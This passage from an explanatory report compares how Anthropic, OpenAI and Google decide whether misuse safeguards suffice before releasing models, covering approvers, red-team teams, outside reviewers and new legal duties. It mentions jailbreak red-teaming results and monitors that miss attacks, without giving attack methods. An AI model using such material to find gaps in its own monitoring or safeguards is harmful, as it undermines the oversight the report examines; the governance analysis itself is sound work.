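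Whoever judges whether the safeguards suffice considers only risk, while whoever approves the model's release can also consider revenue, competitors and the benefits to users. A company's records can show that the judge found the safeguards inadequate and the approver released the model anyway, but only if different people do the two jobs.

### Who has the final word

Anthropic and OpenAI are fairly specific in their frameworks about who judges and who approves, but they write much less about who builds and tests. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the company's policy. The company also briefs and consults an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

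| | Anthropic, 2025 policy | Anthropic, July 2026 policy | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Google, April 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether safeguards suffice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people | Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed governance function |
| Who approves the release | The same two people | The same two people, plus the board and the Trust in one case | Chief executive or a delegate | The governance function must first accept the residual risk |
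| Role of the board | Receives the report before release | Usually receives the report after approval | Can review and reverse decisions | Not specified |

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to share the Safeguards Report and the decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead. They could object but had no vote. The company also asked internal teams and outside experts for feedback, mainly to improve later assessments. On high-stakes issues, the chief executive and the officer would "likely" ask for this feedback before deciding.

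The officer oversaw the policy's implementation, approved deployments, received reports of noncompliance and made judgment calls about what the policy meant. Where the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the officer's or the chief executive's reading. The red-teaming criterion depends on undefined words such as "consistently", so the person responsible for getting the safeguards in place could also help decide what counted as meeting the standard. But it is easier to hold one named officer responsible for a bad decision than a committee.

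By July 2026, under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer share a Risk Report with the board and the Trust promptly after approving it, whereas previously they shared it before acting on it. But the board and the Trust gained a veto, because both must explicitly approve the report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. For example, the two executives could no longer approve the report alone if Anthropic wanted to justify a release, despite a high level of risk across the industry, on the grounds that a rival's chatbot already gives the novice the same help. However, the officer still makes judgment calls about interpretation, which presumably include whether an argument plays a "major role".

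Anthropic also no longer ties its main report to each release. It publishes a separate risk analysis for a model released between its periodic Risk Reports only if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. Anthropic could therefore release a series of modestly improved models between reports while relying on an older analysis.

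OpenAI separates judging from approving, at least on paper. Its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards suffice, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the remaining risk. But the same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions within the group. OpenAI asks the group to keep any further steps it recommends "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. OpenAI also says the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership can decide without it, so the group cannot block a launch by withholding its recommendation or repeatedly asking for more tests.

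OpenAI's advisory group has no veto, but it can still influence decisions. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. An executive who overruled the group would leave a record for the board's Safety and Security Committee, and the board can reverse a decision. The board would have to act quickly, because withdrawing a model from OpenAI's servers would not remove the answers that a novice has already saved.

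The group found the safeguards sufficient for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Astra, and OpenAI released all three. Staff may have fixed the serious problems before the group gave its verdict, or the group may rarely resist what leadership wants. The verdicts alone don't show which explanation is right. A count of how often the group rejected a first proposal or demanded more testing would be better evidence.

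Google can release a model that has reached a tracked or critical capability level to outside users only after the "appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's because release requires the function's approval. But in version 3.1 of its framework, Google does not identify the function or state whom it answers to. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025 and may still have this role. The check is much weaker if the people who give approval answer to whoever wants the product launched, and outsiders can't tell whether they do.

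The people who apply the standard often have a say in rewriting it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Trust, but the board rarely votes on how the standard is applied. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and leadership decides. OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the leaders who approved Astra's release may also approve the standard for its successors.

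### Which teams did the work

None of the three companies requires the people who measure a model's capabilities to test its safeguards too. Anthropic's 2026 policy assigns the risk assessment to "internal subject matter experts", and the other two companies' policies are no more specific. The best evidence of who did the work is what the teams published and how the companies described the teams' jobs.

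At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team grew out of capability work in biology. The 2025 study of Constitutional Classifiers came from a different group, the Safeguards Research Team. The credits on the follow-up study are incomplete, but they suggest that specialists in machine learning and security built the misuse safeguards and organized much of the testing.

OpenAI's Preparedness team began with capability testing in 2023. In its 2025 framework, the company expected safeguards to need planning and coordination "across the company, beyond what's needed to measure capabilities". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists a Head of Preparedness and a Head of Safety Systems as separate posts. These titles suggest that OpenAI had not put all of its safety work under Preparedness, though they are weak evidence of who tries to break its classifiers.

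Staffing figures are even scarcer. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 protections against theft of a model's weights to require 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or related tasks. It gave no comparable figure for the people who would test its misuse safeguards by attacking them or review suspicious conversations. The number of reviewers limits how many flagged conversations a company can act on.

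Capability evaluation and safeguard testing come together when someone judges the results. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then assesses the residual risk. Anthropic now covers capabilities, threat models and safeguards in a single Risk Report. Capability evaluators can still contribute threat models, realistic questions and tests of how well a jailbroken model performs. But the public evidence suggests that the new question of whether safeguards suffice changed the work of the people who judge risk more than it turned capability evaluators into safeguard testers.

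### One team or two

Suppose capability testers discover that a new model can help with a laboratory step where earlier models could not. The safeguards team is still using attack questions written for the previous model, and none covers that step. If both groups work from the same threat model, someone will probably add the missing questions before red-teaming starts. If they work separately, the red team could report excellent results without having tested the most dangerous step.

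Anthropic's 2025 policy called for threat modeling in both the capability assessment and the safeguards assessment. A single team could do the threat modeling once and avoid contradictions between the two assessments. It could also see how their results affect each other. For example, a monitor that misses one attack in ten may be good enough for a model that gives a novice slight help but not for one that gives a great deal. Anthropic found that writing its May 2025 Safeguards Report, which brought much of this evidence together, improved its understanding of the risks, and it extended the practice into Risk Reports.

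The main objection to having a company's own staff judge its safeguards is that they would be grading their own company's work. An engineer who spent a year on a classifier may not look very hard for its flaws, so the company should at least have someone else attack it. But separate testers still work for a company that wants to launch the model, and they may know the target launch date.

There is some evidence of this pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, whom The Decoder described as the company's chief of preparedness, replied that automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance".

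That is a reasonable answer for capability tests that a computer can run overnight. It is less convincing for attacks by people, because that evidence depends heavily on how long they try. Testers found no full universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of red-teaming Anthropic's final classifier system, which supported an upper limit of about one per 580 hours. The same result in a tenth of the time would have supported a limit ten times looser, about one per 58 hours. The company could truthfully report finding none in either case, so a tight schedule can weaken the evidence without anyone hiding a failure.

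A team that judges both capabilities and safeguards might also use its answer on one to justify doing less work on the other. If the safeguards look strong, the team may feel less urgency to finish an expensive study of the model's capabilities. If the capability is in doubt, it may tolerate a known gap in the monitoring. Each choice could be sensible by itself, but together they would leave the company unsure how dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work.

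OpenAI faced a version of this dispute in July 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president role as Heidecke, by then its head of safety, left. Chen (2026) also reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would lead both.

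There is a good technical case for the merger. Refusal training and classifiers that read a model's internal activity are research projects, and they probably work better if researchers plan for them while developing the model. But the merger would make one executive responsible both for producing stronger models and for the staff who might recommend holding those models back. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group oversees the safety rules with the leader of the safety organization. The reported plan would have that leader either run research too or report to the executive who does.

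A company could get many of the benefits of both arrangements by having its teams share threat models and test results while the attackers report to someone who is not responsible for the launch. It could also let more employees check the case. Anthropic now shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Its staff can report a suspected breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer, and at least one board member receives any report about the officer's conduct. A tester whose jailbreak was missing from a Risk Report would have a fair chance of noticing the omission and could report it. These measures protect better against concealment than against optimism that the whole company shares.

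### Governments and private testers

Outsiders don't have the company's stake in a launch, but they depend on the company for access. Most can influence a release only by finding a problem or disagreeing publicly.

| Outside check | What the outsider can see | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Whatever the company shares, which for ChatGPT agent included the monitors' reasoning and internal policy text | None under the companies' frameworks |
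| Private red-teamers | The protected system, sometimes with extra information about its defenses | None |
| Anthropic's external reviewers | A nearly complete Risk Report and answers to some questions | None, but they can publish their disagreements |
| Anthropic's procedural reviewer | Whether the company followed its main procedures | None |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports, internal feedback and regular briefings | A veto if marginal risk plays a major role |

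When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, safety evaluations in the United States and the United Kingdom were voluntary, as The Decoder noted. A government institute can still have a large effect if a company lets it test a system. The UK institute's seven universal attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent led OpenAI to patch its safeguards. But the institute could not have required either the testing or the patches.

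In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to notifying a relevant US government body if a model needed more than baseline protection, so it would send notice even if it thought its safeguards were excellent.

Google has the narrower aim of sharing information with the authorities if a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". That condition no longer applies if Google judges that its safeguards have dealt with the risk. If that judgment is wrong, for example because a monitor misses most attacks, Google would have no reason under this provision to alert the authorities, who might have spotted the mistake.

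OpenAI will work with third parties to test its safeguards privately if it decides that a deployment warrants this and if high-quality testing is available. The second condition is reasonable because few organizations have both skill at jailbreaking and knowledge of dangerous biology, and a weak tester that finds no problems could create false confidence. But OpenAI decides whether each condition is met, and AI companies could make good testers less scarce by hiring them regularly and well before launch.

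In practice, OpenAI has done more than this minimum. FAR.AI and government institutes tested ChatGPT agent, and four private organizations attacked Astra's safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy was somewhat firmer. It committed the company to seeking expert input while developing and conducting its assessments, but left input before the final decision optional. Google says only that it may involve outsiders where appropriate. A company is most tempted to skip an optional check when a launch is close, which is also when its own staff have the least time to test.

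### External review at Anthropic

Anthropic has the most detailed plan for letting outsiders examine the reasoning behind a decision. Its reviewers receive the Risk Report, redacted only where needed to comply with the law or preserve the company's legal rights. They assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its analysis is, say where they disagree, and suggest how the company could reduce the risk further. They also comment on whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

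To count as independent, a reviewing organization cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people conducting the review cannot have close personal relationships with the company's staff. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continuing to work with it and similar companies. This could exclude a specialist red-teaming firm whose only customers are AI developers, even if it knows the safeguards best.

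Anthropic must commission an external review only when a model covered by the report has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. Neither condition concerns misuse, so a model below that threshold would not require a review even if it could give a novice a great deal of help with a biological weapon. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its current models did not yet require external review, but that it was running pilots.

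The Trust can partly fill this gap. Since version 3.2 of the policy took effect on April 29, 2026, it has been able to request a review of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic's policy updates page. It also approves the reviewers. The Trust could therefore request a public or private expert review of the section on biological misuse, but it would first have to notice a reason to ask.

Timing limits what a review can achieve. The chief executive and the officer approve the report, then promptly send it to the board and the Trust. Reviewers get it within a week after that, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments could therefore appear as late as 37 days after the board receives the report, when customers may already have been using the model for weeks. Anthropic hopes to have reviewers finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, and says it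 may require this later.

Reviewers may examine an argument without testing the safeguards themselves. They could notice that a claim about jailbreaks doesn't include the number of hours spent looking for them, or that the estimate of repair time rests on a single incident, but they would be unlikely to discover a new jailbreak by reading the report. A good outside check on sufficiency would need both reviewers and testers, and the reviewers would need to see what the testers found.

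Anthropic's other outside review is narrower. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy. Under the 2025 version, the reviewer could have confirmed that a Safeguards Report reached the board on time, but would not have judged whether the safeguards it described were adequate.

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Those third parties would decide which companies must make a case for safety and which cases are adequate. For Anthropic's own models, they would take over this judgment from the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer.

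### What the law adds

Some of the companies' voluntary practices have become legal duties. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first one. It traces parts of the law in California, New York and the European Union to these frameworks. According to Anthropic, these laws all require companies to create and publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

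OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company understands its duties in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, whose definition of severe harm refers to thousands of casualties. It includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. When it accepts the risk, it documents its justification and the reasonably foreseeable conditions that might invalidate it. For the novice, one such condition might be that a banned user can open a new account within an hour. If OpenAI published conditions this specific, outsiders could watch for them after release.

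European rules also require OpenAI to revisit its judgment. Every six months, it decides whether to update its report on the risks and safeguards of each of its most capable models. It will also do so after a serious incident or a change that materially undermines the case for accepting the risk. It can skip a scheduled update if, for example, the model's capabilities have not materially changed or it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

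These duties leave the judgment inside the company. OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group and from outside experts "as available and appropriate". For European purposes, the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the process. This adds reviewers with legal responsibilities, but the board belongs to the same corporate group. OpenAI also describes procedures for reporting incidents to the authorities and for correcting any failure to follow the European code of practice. Most of these procedures apply after something has gone wrong, and none of the steps OpenAI describes requires a regulator to approve a model before release.

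OpenAI says its protections for model weights include external security audits and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. For misuse safeguards, it says only that it "may" seek outside input on whether they are sufficient.

Part of the reason may be that security auditors can apply established standards. They can check whether several people must approve access to a model's weights and whether the company keeps proper logs. No comparable standard specifies how many hours of red-teaming are enough or how quickly a company must fix a jailbreak. An auditor of misuse safeguards would have to either use the company's own criteria, which would leave much of the judgment with the company, or propose new ones that the company could dispute.
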